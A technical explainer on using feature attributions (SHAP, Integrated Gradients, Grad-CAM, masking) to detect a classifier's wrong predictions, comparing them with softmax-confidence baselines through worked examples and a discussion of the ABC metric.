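# Attribution-based misclassification detectors for image and tabular classifiers

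## Wrong predictions, confidence scores and attributions

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into species or card payments into fraudulent and legitimate ones. Any classifier in practical use makes mistakes, and the right answer isn't available for checking when it makes a prediction. An attribution-based misclassification detector picks out the predictions that are probably wrong. It starts from an attribution, a list of numbers that gives each input feature (a pixel or a table column) a share of the classifier's output for one particular input, and looks for patterns in the list that go with mistakes. Researchers developed attributions to explain classifiers' outputs to people. Using them to detect mistakes relies on the further assumption that wrong predictions often have odd causes, such as an output that depended on the snow behind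 an animal.

Nearly every classifier already outputs a number that can serve as its confidence, and low confidence is also associated with mistakes. Computing attributions takes extra time, so a detector built on them is worth using only if it catches mistakes that the confidence number misses.

### The task

Let x be the input, ŷ the class that the classifier predicts, and y the true class. An error detector receives x, ŷ and anything it can compute from the classifier, but never y. It returns a score, and here a high score means the prediction is probably right. The user picks a threshold, accepts every prediction that scores above it, and passes the rest to a person or a slower model. This is called selective classification, and *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, traces it to C. K. Chow's "reject option". The share of predictions the user accepts is called the coverage.

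The terms failure detection, failure prediction and misclassification detection also refer to much the same task. A score should rank correct predictions above wrong ones, but it doesn't have to be a probability.

### Confidence scores

A neural network classifier ends in a layer that outputs one number per class, the logits z₁, z₂ and so on. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

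pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

One can read these as class probabilities, although nothing guarantees that predictions with p = 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Three confidence scores follow directly:

- maximum softmax probability: the largest of the pᵢ, which belongs to the predicted class
- margin: the largest pᵢ minus the second largest (some authors take the same difference between logits)
- softmax entropy: H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it evenly, so that low entropy means high confidence

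If a three-class classifier outputs logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which sum to 11.21. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The maximum softmax probability is therefore 0.66 and the margin is 0.42. The entropy is 0.27 + 0.34 + 0.23, or about 0.85, and the maximum for three classes is ln 3 = 1.10.

The scores can rank predictions differently. Another output, with probabilities 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17, has the same maximum as the previous one. Its margin is larger, at 0.49, which makes the prediction look safer, but its entropy is also higher, at 0.88, which makes it look riskier. When there are only two classes and the model predicts the one with the higher probability, each score determines the other two, and all three put any set of predictions in the same order.

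Yes/no tasks often use a decision threshold other than one half because the positive class is rare. The natural confidence score is then the distance from that threshold. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measure it on the logit scale, as logit(p) − logit(t), where p is the predicted probability, t is the threshold and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). If p = 0.35 and t = 0.20, the decision is "yes" and the distance is −0.62 + 1.39 = 0.77. The larger class probability is 0.65, but it belongs to "no", so it doesn't measure confidence in the decision.

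### Measuring an error detector

Suppose a classifier has made six predictions and we know their true labels. The table lists the predictions from most to least confident. The last column gives the error rate if the user accepts only the predictions in that row and the rows above it.

| Prediction | Confidence | Outcome | Coverage | Error rate among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | correct | 1/6 | 0 |
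| B | 0.92 | correct | 2/6 | 0 |
| C | 0.88 | wrong | 3/6 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.75 | correct | 4/6 | 0.25 |
| E | 0.61 | correct | 5/6 | 0.20 |
| F | 0.48 | wrong | 6/6 | 0.33 |

The error AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The four correct and two wrong predictions here form eight pairs. All four correct predictions score above F, but only A and B score above C, so six of the eight pairs are in the right order and the error AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ordering would give 1, and random scores would give about 0.5.

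The last column, plotted against coverage, is the risk-coverage curve. Reading the column from the bottom row upwards shows what happens as the user drops the least confident predictions. Dropping F lowers the error rate from 0.33 to 0.20. Dropping E and then D raises it again, because both are correct predictions, while C, a confident mistake, stays in. Researchers call mistakes like C silent failures. Attributions would have to help catch these mistakes, since filtering by confidence leaves them in.

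The area under the curve, AURC, summarizes the whole curve in one number. For a finite list it is the average of the last column, 0.186 here, and lower is better. Shin and Kim (2026) explain a known defect of AURC in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. A more accurate classifier gets a lower AURC even if the ordering is poor, because it makes fewer errors. They therefore subtract the lowest AURC that any ordering could reach, which gives the excess AURC. In the toy list, the lowest AURC is 0.089, with C and F both at the bottom, so the detector's excess AURC is 0.097. They also report a variant, AUGRC, that replaces the error rate among the kept predictions with the share of all predictions that are both kept and wrong (0.139 in the toy list). Some benchmarks plot accuracy against the share of rejected predictions, which gives the same curve flipped.

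All of these measures evaluate how well a score ranks predictions and leave the choice of threshold open. A detector in use needs a threshold, and one set on data from one source transfers poorly to data from others. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) set a threshold on the maximum softmax probability, aiming for 95% accuracy among accepted retinal photographs. On test images from the same source, accuracy was 94.7% at 88% coverage. On two outside collections, with the same threshold, it was 85.0% at 67% coverage and 66.5% at 59%. *ShiftGuard* puts a statistical bound on the error rate, with targets of 5% and 10% and as few as 250 labelled images to set the rule, but its experiments use only images from the classifier's training distribution.

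### Attributions

An attribution divides a target output, S, among the features. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, note that for classifiers S is usually the output for the correct class. The correct class is unknown when an error detector runs, so the detector has to use the output for the predicted class. S may be the logit or the softmax probability, and the choice changes the attribution values.

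The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the partial derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the output would change if feature i changed by a very small amount. A saliency map shows this gradient for each pixel of an image, usually in absolute value. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, which distinguishes evidence for the class from evidence against it. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's own value gives Gradient × Input. Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model of a person's capital in ten years, 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums placed in two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment looks far more important. But if the person has put 10,000 into the first and 100 into the second, the products, which measure how much each investment contributes to the total, are 10,500 and 1,000, so most of the capital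 comes from the first.

Leave-one-out masking needs no derivatives. It replaces feature i with a neutral value, often zero, runs the classifier again and records the drop S(x) − S(x without i). This drop is easy to interpret, but the classifier has to run once per feature. For images, Ancona and colleagues mention that one such method can take up to hours for a single picture. Masking square patches instead of single pixels is faster, but the result then depends on the patch size. In their example, the map concentrates on the main subject of the photograph only when the patches are large.

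Integrated Gradients replaces the single gradient at x by an average. It requires a reference input r, a neutral input such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from r to x:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × (average of ∂S/∂xᵢ along the line from r to x)

In practice, a program averages the gradients at points along the line. The attributions then sum to S(x) − S(r), a property called completeness.

SHAP values come from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout among players who earned it together. For a classifier, the features start at their reference values and are switched to their actual values one at a time. The Shapley value of feature i is the change in the output when feature i is switched, averaged over all possible orders. With n features there are n! orders, so software has to approximate the average. For images, Chapagai and colleagues use a gradient-based estimate with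 50 training-hospital radiographs as the background and 100 samples per explanation. When a background set replaces the single reference input, the values sum to the output minus the average output over that set.

Two small functions show how far these methods can differ on the same input. In both examples, each feature equals 1 and has a reference value of 0. The function x₁·x₂ has an output of 1, which requires both features. The gradient, Gradient × Input and leave-one-out masking each assign 1 to both features, for a total of twice the output. Integrated Gradients and SHAP assign one half to each. The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) also has an output of 1, but either feature alone is enough to produce it. The gradient is 0 for both features because a small change doesn't affect the output, and masking also gives 0 because the output stays at 1 when one feature is removed. Integrated Gradients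 and SHAP again assign one half to each. For this second function, a detector that uses gradients would receive a vector of zeros, while one that uses SHAP values would receive two equal, nonzero values. The word "attribution" is therefore too loose to describe a detector's input, and results with one method may not hold for another.

Grad-CAM is specific to image networks. A convolutional network turns a picture into a series of stacks of coarse grids, called channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM takes the last stack, computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell, and averages the gradients within each channel to get that channel's weight. It then takes the weighted sum of the channels and keeps only the positive values, which form a coarse map that software enlarges to the size of the picture. In the convolutional network of Chapagai and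 colleagues, a 320-by-320-pixel radiograph yields a map of 10 by 10 cells. Such a map can show which region of the chest contains the evidence, but not its outline. LIME, which also appears in tests of error detectors, hides random combinations of image segments, records the outputs (1,000 per image in the same study) and fits a linear model to them. The model's coefficients are the attributions.

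### From an attribution to an error score

An attribution is a vector with one entry per input feature, but an error detector has to return a single number. Researchers have converted the vector into a number in four ways.

The most direct method is to train a second classifier on the raw attribution vectors of right and wrong predictions, so that it learns which patterns distinguish them. This requires examples of wrong predictions, and an accurate classifier makes few. A classifier with 98% accuracy makes only 200 errors on 10,000 labelled cases.

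Other detectors summarise how widely the attribution spreads, for instance by its standard deviation or its entropy. To compute the entropy, they take the absolute values of the attributions, divide them by their sum so that they add to 1, and apply the softmax entropy formula over features instead of classes. Four features with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94, compared with 1.39 for four equal shares. It is not obvious in advance whether low or high entropy should worry the user, because a wrong prediction might rest on one misleading patch or on faint evidence from across the input.

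A detector can also use the location of the attribution if someone can specify where the evidence should be. It divides the share of the attribution that falls inside that region by the share of the image that the region covers. If 60% of the attribution falls in a region that covers 40% of the image, the ratio is 1.5, whereas evenly spread attribution would give 1. Chapagai and colleagues use this ratio for the chest in radiographs. The method suits medical images, where anatomy determines the region, better than holiday photographs or tables of bank data.

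The remaining approach is to perturb the input and measure what changes. The detector may add a little noise and compare the attributions before and after, or it may mask the features with the largest attributions and check whether the predicted class stays the same. In the second case, the attribution only determines which features to mask, and the score comes from the change in the classifier's output. Each perturbation requires at least one more run of the classifier.

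### Ordinary errors, adversarial inputs and unfamiliar inputs

Papers on error detection test detectors on different kinds of problem, and success on one kind is weak evidence that a detector will work on the others. An ordinary error is a wrong prediction on an unmanipulated input, such as a husky classified as a wolf.

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered, usually imperceptibly, to make the classifier err. The attacker typically uses the classifier's own gradients to search for the alteration, and can continue until the wrong class has a high softmax probability. Confidence may then be a weak baseline, so a detector that outperforms it is not necessarily good. Unlike ordinary errors, adversarial inputs can also be designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows how the detector works can include it in the search, and such an adaptive attack may fool both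 the classifier and the detector.

Inputs from outside the training distribution form a further group. *TASTE* (2026) tests detectors of such inputs around CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It separates pictures with entirely different content from blurred or noisy ones, geometrically distorted ones and adversarial ones. Its results vary a good deal between these groups, partly because only some of the inputs have a right answer. Every prediction on a photograph of a house number is a mistake, because the ten classes are all animals and vehicles, but the classifier may well label a foggy photograph of a truck correctly. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag both, and if the task is to find errors, flagging the correctly classified truck would be a false alarm. The detector would also fail to flag the ordinary husky, which is as familiar as any other dog in the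 training set.

Shin and Kim confirm this on ImageNet, the standard collection of natural photographs in 1,000 classes. Scores that measure how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation were designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, and they are consistently worse than the maximum softmax probability at ranking a classifier's errors.

### How strong confidence is as a baseline

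A 2017 paper by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel made the maximum softmax probability the standard baseline for detecting wrong predictions. They found that correct predictions tend to have a higher maximum than wrong ones on vision, language and speech tasks. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) calls thresholding this score the "softmax response" baseline and credits it to Hendrycks and Gimpel and to Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv. The score requires no computation beyond the prediction itself, and more elaborate scores have had trouble outperforming it since.

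Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared 9 confidence scores on 6 datasets, using test data of the same kind as the training data. None of the advanced scores consistently beat the softmax baseline, and scores known for better out-of-distribution detection or calibration did not necessarily find more errors. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared methods from several research communities that had each used their own tests, and found that the plain softmax response was the best overall. Bungert, Kobelke and Jäger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, added distribution shifts on four biomedical datasets and found that no common score reliably prevented silent failures. Confidence scores are thus hard to beat but still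 miss many confident mistakes, which leaves room for a better detector.

The largest recent test in medical imaging seems to be a 2026 preprint by Steinmetz, Frouin, Morard and Buvat on failure detection under realistic distribution shifts. Its code page, *FailCatcher* by pstnmz, lists ten scores, eight internal test sets (including breast, blood-cell and skin images) and three external ones. Chapagai and colleagues cite the preprint and work by Bernhardt and colleagues for the finding that no confidence score consistently outperforms simple baselines across tasks and shifts. One of the ten scores uses attributions. It measures the distance from an input to its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer, with each hidden feature weighted by its SHAP value. The page also lists an unweighted version of this distance, so comparing the two shows what the SHAP weights add to the distance,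 but not what they would add to confidence.

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested many uncertainty methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, in a benchmark that accompanies the software package *probly*. They rejected predictions in order of uncertainty and averaged the area under the accuracy-rejection curve over three training runs. The single unmodified network was "highly competitive", although some methods beat it. How the underlying ensemble of several networks was built seemed to matter more than the choice of mathematical formalism for the uncertainty. Evidential methods, which train one network to output a distribution over probability distributions, were consistently worse than the single network. But on photographs of textures and of wild plants and animals from outside the training distribution, ensembles and some other methods clearly beat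 the single network. A paper that reports only out-of-distribution tests will therefore make its method look more useful for finding ordinary errors than it is.

Shin and Kim partly explain why confidence is so hard to improve on. They built error scores from distances in the last hidden layer of a vision transformer and found that the maximum softmax probability already contained most of what a better distance picked up, which was how clearly the input belonged to its class. One would expect the layer to hold much more unused information, because the softmax probability compresses its 768 dimensions into one number, and at any given input a small step in 767 of them leaves that number unchanged. When they varied the ingredients of the distance score one at a time, the most important was whether the distance was measured to examples of the predicted class or to all training examples. This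 choice changed the score's AUROC by 5.6 percentage points, but by only about 0.2 points once the distance was combined with the softmax probability.

A narrower signal remained useful when combined with the softmax probability. The detector CANARY removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most, then uses the remaining directions to measure how far an input lies from correctly classified training examples of the predicted class. It combines this distance with the softmax probability using a single weight, tuned on ordinary validation images. Over five networks and 385 combinations of network and shifted test data, CANARY matched or improved the excess AURC of the softmax probability in 382, so the layer does contain information that confidence lacks. The gain was larger when the softmax probability ranked errors poorly. Of two versions of the same transformer that differed only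 in this ranking, the worse one gained 0.42 percentage points and the better one 0.08. CANARY uses distances between hidden features, and attributions may behave differently. But if the pattern carries over, a detector will show a larger gain on a classifier whose confidence ranks errors poorly than on one whose confidence ranks them well.

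## What an attribution can add to a confidence score

CANARY improved slightly on the softmax probability because the network's last hidden layer contains information that the softmax probability leaves out. An attribution comes from the same network and input, so it might contain some of that information too, though the attribution method limits how much.

### The upper limit

A trained classifier with fixed weights computes hidden activations from an input x, then computes a confidence score from those activations. An attribution method starts from the same x and the same weights. Neither calculation uses the true label, so an attribution is not guaranteed to be related to whether the prediction is correct. Testing for that relationship requires labelled examples.

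Two inputs with the same confidence score usually have different attributions, because an attribution has one entry per feature. If the classifier makes more errors on inputs with one kind of attribution than on others with the same confidence, the attribution adds information about correctness that the score lacks.

An attribution can't carry more information than the input x, because x and the model's weights fully determine it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove this in *Explanations are a Means to an End* for an ideal agent who knows how every signal relates to the truth and always chooses the best action. They call an explanation a "garbling" of the features and the prediction, meaning a processed copy that is at best equally informative. An agent who already has the features and the prediction therefore gains nothing from the explanation. By the same argument, the agent gains nothing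 from the prediction if the features include everything the model received.

Some attributions also add no information beyond the classifier's hidden activations. In a network of ReLU units, which output either their input or zero, the gradient of a logit with respect to the input depends only on the weights and on which units are active. The activations of all layers together therefore determine this gradient, although those of the last layer alone may not. Integrated Gradients and SHAP also run the classifier on other inputs. These are derived from x and the reference inputs, and any random sampling adds only noise.

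Unlike an ideal agent, a detector that learns from 200 wrong predictions can't extract everything that 100,000 pixel values reveal about correctness. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can help a limited agent use information that the features already contain. An attribution may help a detector in the same way, by presenting part of the input's information in a form that is easier to learn from, but how much it helps has to be tested. In an example about whether to order a biopsy, Guo and colleagues measured how much an ideal agent could gain from each explanation alone. The agent gained less from LIME or SHAP than from seeing a similar case, and much less from any of the explanations than from the full features.

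### Recovering the score from the attribution

The attributions that Integrated Gradients or SHAP assigns to an input sum to S(x) − S(r), where for SHAP S(r) is the average output over the background set. This property is called completeness, and Ancona and colleagues note that it is also called "Summation to Delta" and, in game theory, "Efficiency". DeepLIFT, a faster approximation of Integrated Gradients, is designed to satisfy completeness but fails to in networks that multiply activations together, such as some recurrent networks.

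For a binary classifier with SHAP values on the logit scale, the average output is a constant b, the base logit. Adding an input's SHAP values to b gives the classifier's logit for that input, which the logistic function converts to a probability. A detector that receives raw SHAP values therefore receives the classifier's score split across the features. Even a logistic regression can recover the score by giving every SHAP value the same weight. To obtain the margin, the detector must also compute the score's absolute distance from the decision threshold, which a small neural network or a set of decision trees can learn from examples.

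With more than two classes, the information in the sum of the SHAP values depends on which output they explain. SHAP values for the predicted class's softmax probability sum to the maximum softmax probability minus the base value. SHAP values for the predicted class's logit give only that logit when added to the base value, and the softmax probability also depends on the other logits. SHAP values for every class's logit, together with the base values, recover the full vector of logits.

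Suppose a detector trained on SHAP values reaches an error AUROC of 0.85, but the paper reports no confidence baseline. The detector may only have learned to add up the SHAP values and so recover the classifier's confidence. The result is therefore not evidence that the explanation itself helps find errors.

Other attributions can reveal confidence as well. In some image networks, the map behind Grad-CAM sums to the class score apart from a constant, and attributions to the last hidden layer can be the very terms that the network adds to form the logit. Gradients reveal it through their size. If a yes/no classifier has logit z and probability p, the chain rule gives

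∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) × ∂z/∂xᵢ

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.01 at p = 0.99. Confident predictions therefore tend to have small gradients, and a detector can learn this from the gradient's overall size, without using how it is distributed across the input features.

Dividing the absolute attributions by their sum gives shares that add to 1 for every input, so a detector can no longer calculate confidence from their total. The entropy of the shares can still be correlated with confidence, but a detector can't calculate one from the other.

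### Two loan applicants

An invented example shows what an attribution might add to the information in a confidence score. A lender's classifier predicts whether applicants will repay, using three features and a base logit of 0.

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 | 4.0, −1.5, −0.5 |
| Logit (their sum) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Probability of repayment | 0.88 | 0.88 |
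| Shares of the absolute total | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.67, 0.25, 0.08 |
| Entropy of the shares (nats) | 1.03 | 0.82 |

The classifier is equally confident about both applicants. All three features count in favour of the first. Only one counts in favour of the second, but it outweighs the two that count against.

Suppose that half of the predictions with a probability of 0.88 have attributions like the first applicant's and half have attributions like the second's. If the first group is wrong 8% of the time and the second 16%, the overall error rate is 12%, which matches a probability of 0.88, so the classifier is calibrated on average at this score. The attribution still adds information, because a lender can use it to accept only the first group and have an error rate of 8%. The confidence score cannot separate the groups because it is the same for both. If both groups were wrong 12% of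 the time, the attributions would differ just as much but would not help the lender tell which predictions are more likely to be correct.

Even in the useful version of the example, entropy ranks errors only modestly well. Among predictions with this score, confidence has an error AUROC of 0.50 and entropy has 0.59, although one group is wrong twice as often as the other. Entropy also ignores the signs of the SHAP values. Values of 4.0, 1.5 and 0.5 sum to 6.0 and give a probability of 0.998, but they have the same entropy as the second applicant's values, so a detector that uses entropy alone would treat the two predictions alike.

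Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study this variation in true error rates among inputs with the same score. They measure it with the grouping loss, which is one part of a classifier's expected error. The other parts are the calibration loss, which measures how far each score is from the average true probability among inputs with that score, and an irreducible part that comes from randomness in the labels. With squared error, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities at a fixed score. In the loan example, the true probabilities of a correct prediction are 0.92 and 0.84, so the grouping loss is 0.04² = 0.0016. The total expected squared error is 0.1056, and if the input contains no further information, the remaining 0.104 is irreducible.

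Since nobody knows the true probabilities of real inputs, Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They group predictions by score, divide each group into regions using the network's last hidden layer, and compare the regions' error rates. They tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Most had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same classes. They also found grouping loss on artificially corrupted photographs, but little or none on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Recalibrating the scores left it unchanged. These results suggest that a detector can add more to confidence on unfamiliar images than on ordinary ones. Because the estimate is a lower bound based on fairly simple regions, it may have missed some variation on ordinary photographs.

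Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, asked the loan question about a different signal. They applied six mild changes to each image, including a rotation, blur and noise, and recorded how often the predicted class stayed the same and how much the confidence moved. They prove that a change can alter the predicted class only if

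margin ≤ √2 × (length of the change in the logit vector)

where the margin is the gap between the two largest logits. With a margin of 3, the logit vector has to move by at least 2.12. A stable prediction may therefore just be one with a large margin. Stability can add information only if wrong predictions move differently from correct ones with the same clean output. On unmanipulated images this hardly happened. Among predictions with similar margins, the size of the movement had an error AUROC of 0.515, close to chance. The combined stability score also ranked errors worse than the maximum softmax probability in every model family, at 8 to 15 times the computing cost for one large group of networks. The inequality makes no assumption about the change to the input, so it also applies when a detector masks the features with the largest attributions.

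### Three baselines

How much we can conclude about attributions from a detector's gain depends on the baseline. The weakest reasonable one is the confidence baseline, which ranks predictions by maximum softmax probability or margin. It needs no training and uses labels only to set the threshold.

The output-vector baseline uses all of the class probabilities. Its advantage is that it can take account of which classes compete. A prediction of 0.6 cat and 0.4 dog has the same maximum, margin and entropy as one of 0.6 cat and 0.4 truck, although the classifier may confuse cats with dogs far more often. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, learn a weight d for each pair of classes from examples of right and wrong predictions. Their uncertainty score is

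s(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

with dᵢᵢ = 0. The weight is large if the two classes share probability more in wrong predictions than in correct ones. With a weight of 1 for cat and dog and 0.2 for cat and truck, the two predictions score 0.48 and 0.10, so the first looks riskier.

The experiments tested the score on two collections of small photographs, using two network designs and five training methods. At a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, the score accepted the smallest share of errors in 11 of the 20 combinations. The AUROC was similar for all methods, so the improvement was limited to part of the ranking. In a yes/no task, the output vector contains only the confidence and the predicted class. The class can still matter, because "yes" and "no" predictions often have different error rates.

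The same-labels baseline is a detector trained on the raw features or hidden activations, with the same examples of right and wrong predictions as the attribution detector. Those examples contain information that a confidence score doesn't have. If a bank's classifier often errs on self-employed applicants, a second model can learn this from the employment column without any SHAP values. An attribution detector may therefore outperform a confidence score because it was trained on these labels. If it also outperforms the same-labels baseline, that would suggest that the attribution presents the information in a more useful form.

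Joung, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Probing Network Decisions*, built a detector that could serve as this baseline. It is a small network that takes the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer and predicts "hit" or "miss". Its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.98 on handwritten digits and between 0.84 and 0.86 on three harder image collections. They reported no confidence baseline, so we don't know how much the detector adds to a confidence score. They found that the predictions it labelled as hits had significantly higher maximum probabilities and lower softmax entropies, and took this as evidence that it detects the classifier's uncertainty, but it may have relearned what the softmax probability already gives.

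Their results also show why accuracy is a poor measure for an error detector. On photographs of clothing, the detector was right in 92.3% of cases, but the classifier's accuracy was 92.9%, so labelling every prediction as correct would have done slightly better.

### The added-value test

The added-value test compares two detectors that differ only in whether they receive the attribution. Chapagai and colleagues used logistic models. In its simplest form, with confidence c, attribution score e and logistic function σ, the test compares

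- without attribution: s₁ = σ(β₀ + β₁c)
- with attribution: s₂ = σ(γ₀ + γ₁c + γ₂e)

The value an attribution adds is the difference in error AUROC between a model that includes it and one that doesn't, with both fitted to the same labelled predictions and tested on other predictions. Including the output vector or the hidden activations in both models makes the baseline stronger. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, both models received the margin and a measure of how much mirroring the radiograph changed the probability.

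The evaluation has to use held-out data because adding an input never worsens a detector's best fit to the data used to fit it. A linear detector with 100 attribution values can usually separate any 101 predictions perfectly into right and wrong, even if the values are random numbers. Guo and colleagues warn that high-dimensional signals can produce such "spuriously perfect" performance. They group similar signals and choose the grouping by its performance on held-out data. Related cases also have to stay on the same side of the split. Chapagai and colleagues divided their radiographs by patient, so that the detector couldn't benefit from recognising a patient from the fitting data.

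The classifier's own training examples are not a good source of errors for fitting the detector either. In Joung and colleagues' experiment with small colour photographs, accuracy was 91% on the training images and 80% on the test images. Errors on training images are rarer, and they are cases the classifier got wrong even though it was trained on the correct labels. A detector fitted to them may miss the more common errors on new images.

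A low correlation between an attribution score and confidence doesn't show that the score helps detect errors, because the score may also be unrelated to correctness. Chapagai and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.15 in absolute value between the margin and their location ratio when the classifier reported a finding, but adding the ratio didn't help.

The other shortcut is to compare predictions within bands of similar confidence. In a band from 0.80 to 0.90, a score that only tracks confidence still distinguishes 0.81 from 0.89, so it appears to add information. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that such bands inflate the estimated grouping loss, and they subtract a correction for this inflation.

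### Mixed test sets

A test set that combines different groups can make an attribution look informative when it only identifies the group. Suppose a classifier predicts "cat" and "truck" equally often, and is wrong in 25% of the cat predictions and 5% of the truck predictions. Suppose attributions are always more spread out for cat predictions than for truck predictions, but the spread is unrelated to correctness within each class. The error AUROC of the spread is then 0.50 within each class but 0.70 for the two together. The pooled ranking is useful, but the predicted class would give the same ranking without computing an attribution. Both detectors in the added-value test should therefore receive the predicted class as an input, and results should also be reported for each predicted class.

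This happens in real data. Chapagai and colleagues tested their location ratio on radiographs from two hospitals in Hanoi. Its error AUROC was 0.618 over all the findings that their convolutional network reported, but the median was 0.53 when they calculated it separately for each type of finding.

An attribution can add more to a confidence score when natural and adversarial inputs are mixed. Kalita and Singh attacked their classifiers by changing each pixel by about two brightness levels out of 255. Their stability score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the maximum softmax probability. An AUROC below 0.5 means the attacked images usually had higher confidence than the clean ones.

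Imagine a test set with 950 correct predictions, 50 ordinary errors and 500 errors caused by attacks. On the attacks, the detector has an AUROC of 0.83 and the confidence score has 0.37, as in that experiment. On the ordinary errors, suppose the detector is at chance, 0.50, and confidence reaches 0.85. Ten of every eleven errors come from attacks, so the combined AUROC is 0.80 for the detector and 0.41 for confidence. If a paper reports only the combined figures, the detector looks like the better choice even for a user who faces no attacker, although confidence would work much better for that user.

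## Stability after masking the most important features: the ABC metric

An attack can make a classifier assign a high probability to the wrong class, and a confidence score then gives no warning of the error. *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) proposed masking the features on which the prediction depends most and counting how often the predicted class stays the same. The resulting score, called attribution-based confidence (ABC), was an early error detector built on attributions. It needs only the trained classifier, not training data, labelled examples or a second model.

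The paper illustrates this with a photograph of a yawl, a small sailing boat. The classifier still predicts "yawl" after the pixels with the largest attributions are masked. When an attacker pastes a specially designed picture of a banana into the photograph, the classifier predicts "banana", but it predicts "yawl" again on many of the masked copies.

### The algorithm

ABC takes four steps:

1. Compute the attribution Aⱼ of every feature for the predicted class.
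2. Give each feature a selection probability, P(j) = |Aⱼ/xⱼ| / Σₖ |Aₖ/xₖ|.
3. Make S copies of the input, in which the selected features take their values from the reference input (all zeros, which for an image means black).
4. Run the classifier on the copies and report the share that keep the original predicted class.

The pseudocode doesn't specify whether to change one randomly drawn feature in each copy or to change each feature independently with its own probability. The probabilities sum to 1, so either way each copy has one changed feature on average. A single pixel rarely matters in a photograph, and the yawl illustration masks far more, first the top 0.2% of attributions and then the top 4%, or roughly 100 and 2,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Anyone who reimplements ABC has to choose how many features to change, and this choice affects the score.

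For the two loan applicants from the previous section, suppose the lender's classifier has the logit 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and predicts repayment when the logit is positive. The features are scaled so that the average applicant, which is also the reference input, has zero for every feature. Each copy of an applicant differs from the original in one feature.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
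| Selection probability (both applicants) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First applicant: value | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| First applicant: attribution | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| First applicant: logit after masking | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Second applicant: value | 2.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Second applicant: attribution | 4.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Second applicant: logit after masking | −2.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The first applicant's prediction stays the same in every copy, so ABC is 1. The second applicant's prediction flips in the half of the copies where feature 1 is masked, so ABC is 0.5. With 100 copies, this estimate would have a standard error of 0.05. ABC therefore distinguishes two predictions with the same confidence score, but whether the second is more likely to be wrong is an open question.

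### Dividing the attribution by the feature value

Random sampling would waste most of the copies, because changing most pixels has no effect. Jha and colleagues want to find the features to which the output is most sensitive, and argue that Aⱼ/xⱼ approximates that sensitivity, the partial derivative ∂S/∂xⱼ.

With Integrated Gradients and an all-zero reference input, the ratio Aⱼ/xⱼ is exactly gⱼ, the average gradient along the line from zero to x. The claim is that the average gradient along the line is close to the gradient at its end, and it rests on two assumptions. One is completeness, which allows them to write a change in the output as the sum of the changes in the attributions. If feature j changes slightly, they take the relevant change to be that of its own attribution:

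∂Aⱼ/∂xⱼ = gⱼ + xⱼ × ∂gⱼ/∂xⱼ

The other assumption is that the linear term dominates, so they drop the second term and keep gⱼ = Aⱼ/xⱼ.

The two small functions from the introduction show where this fails. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) with both features at 1, the ratio is one half but the true gradient is 0, because the output has saturated. One of the conference's reviewers objected that Integrated Gradients is designed to credit saturated features, so it can't also approximate a derivative that is zero. For x₁·x₂, again with both features at 1, the ratio is one half and the true gradient is 1. The dropped term is zero here, and the error arises because the derivation ignores that changing x₁ also changes the attribution of x₂. The derivation therefore works only if the features act additively, or nearly so.

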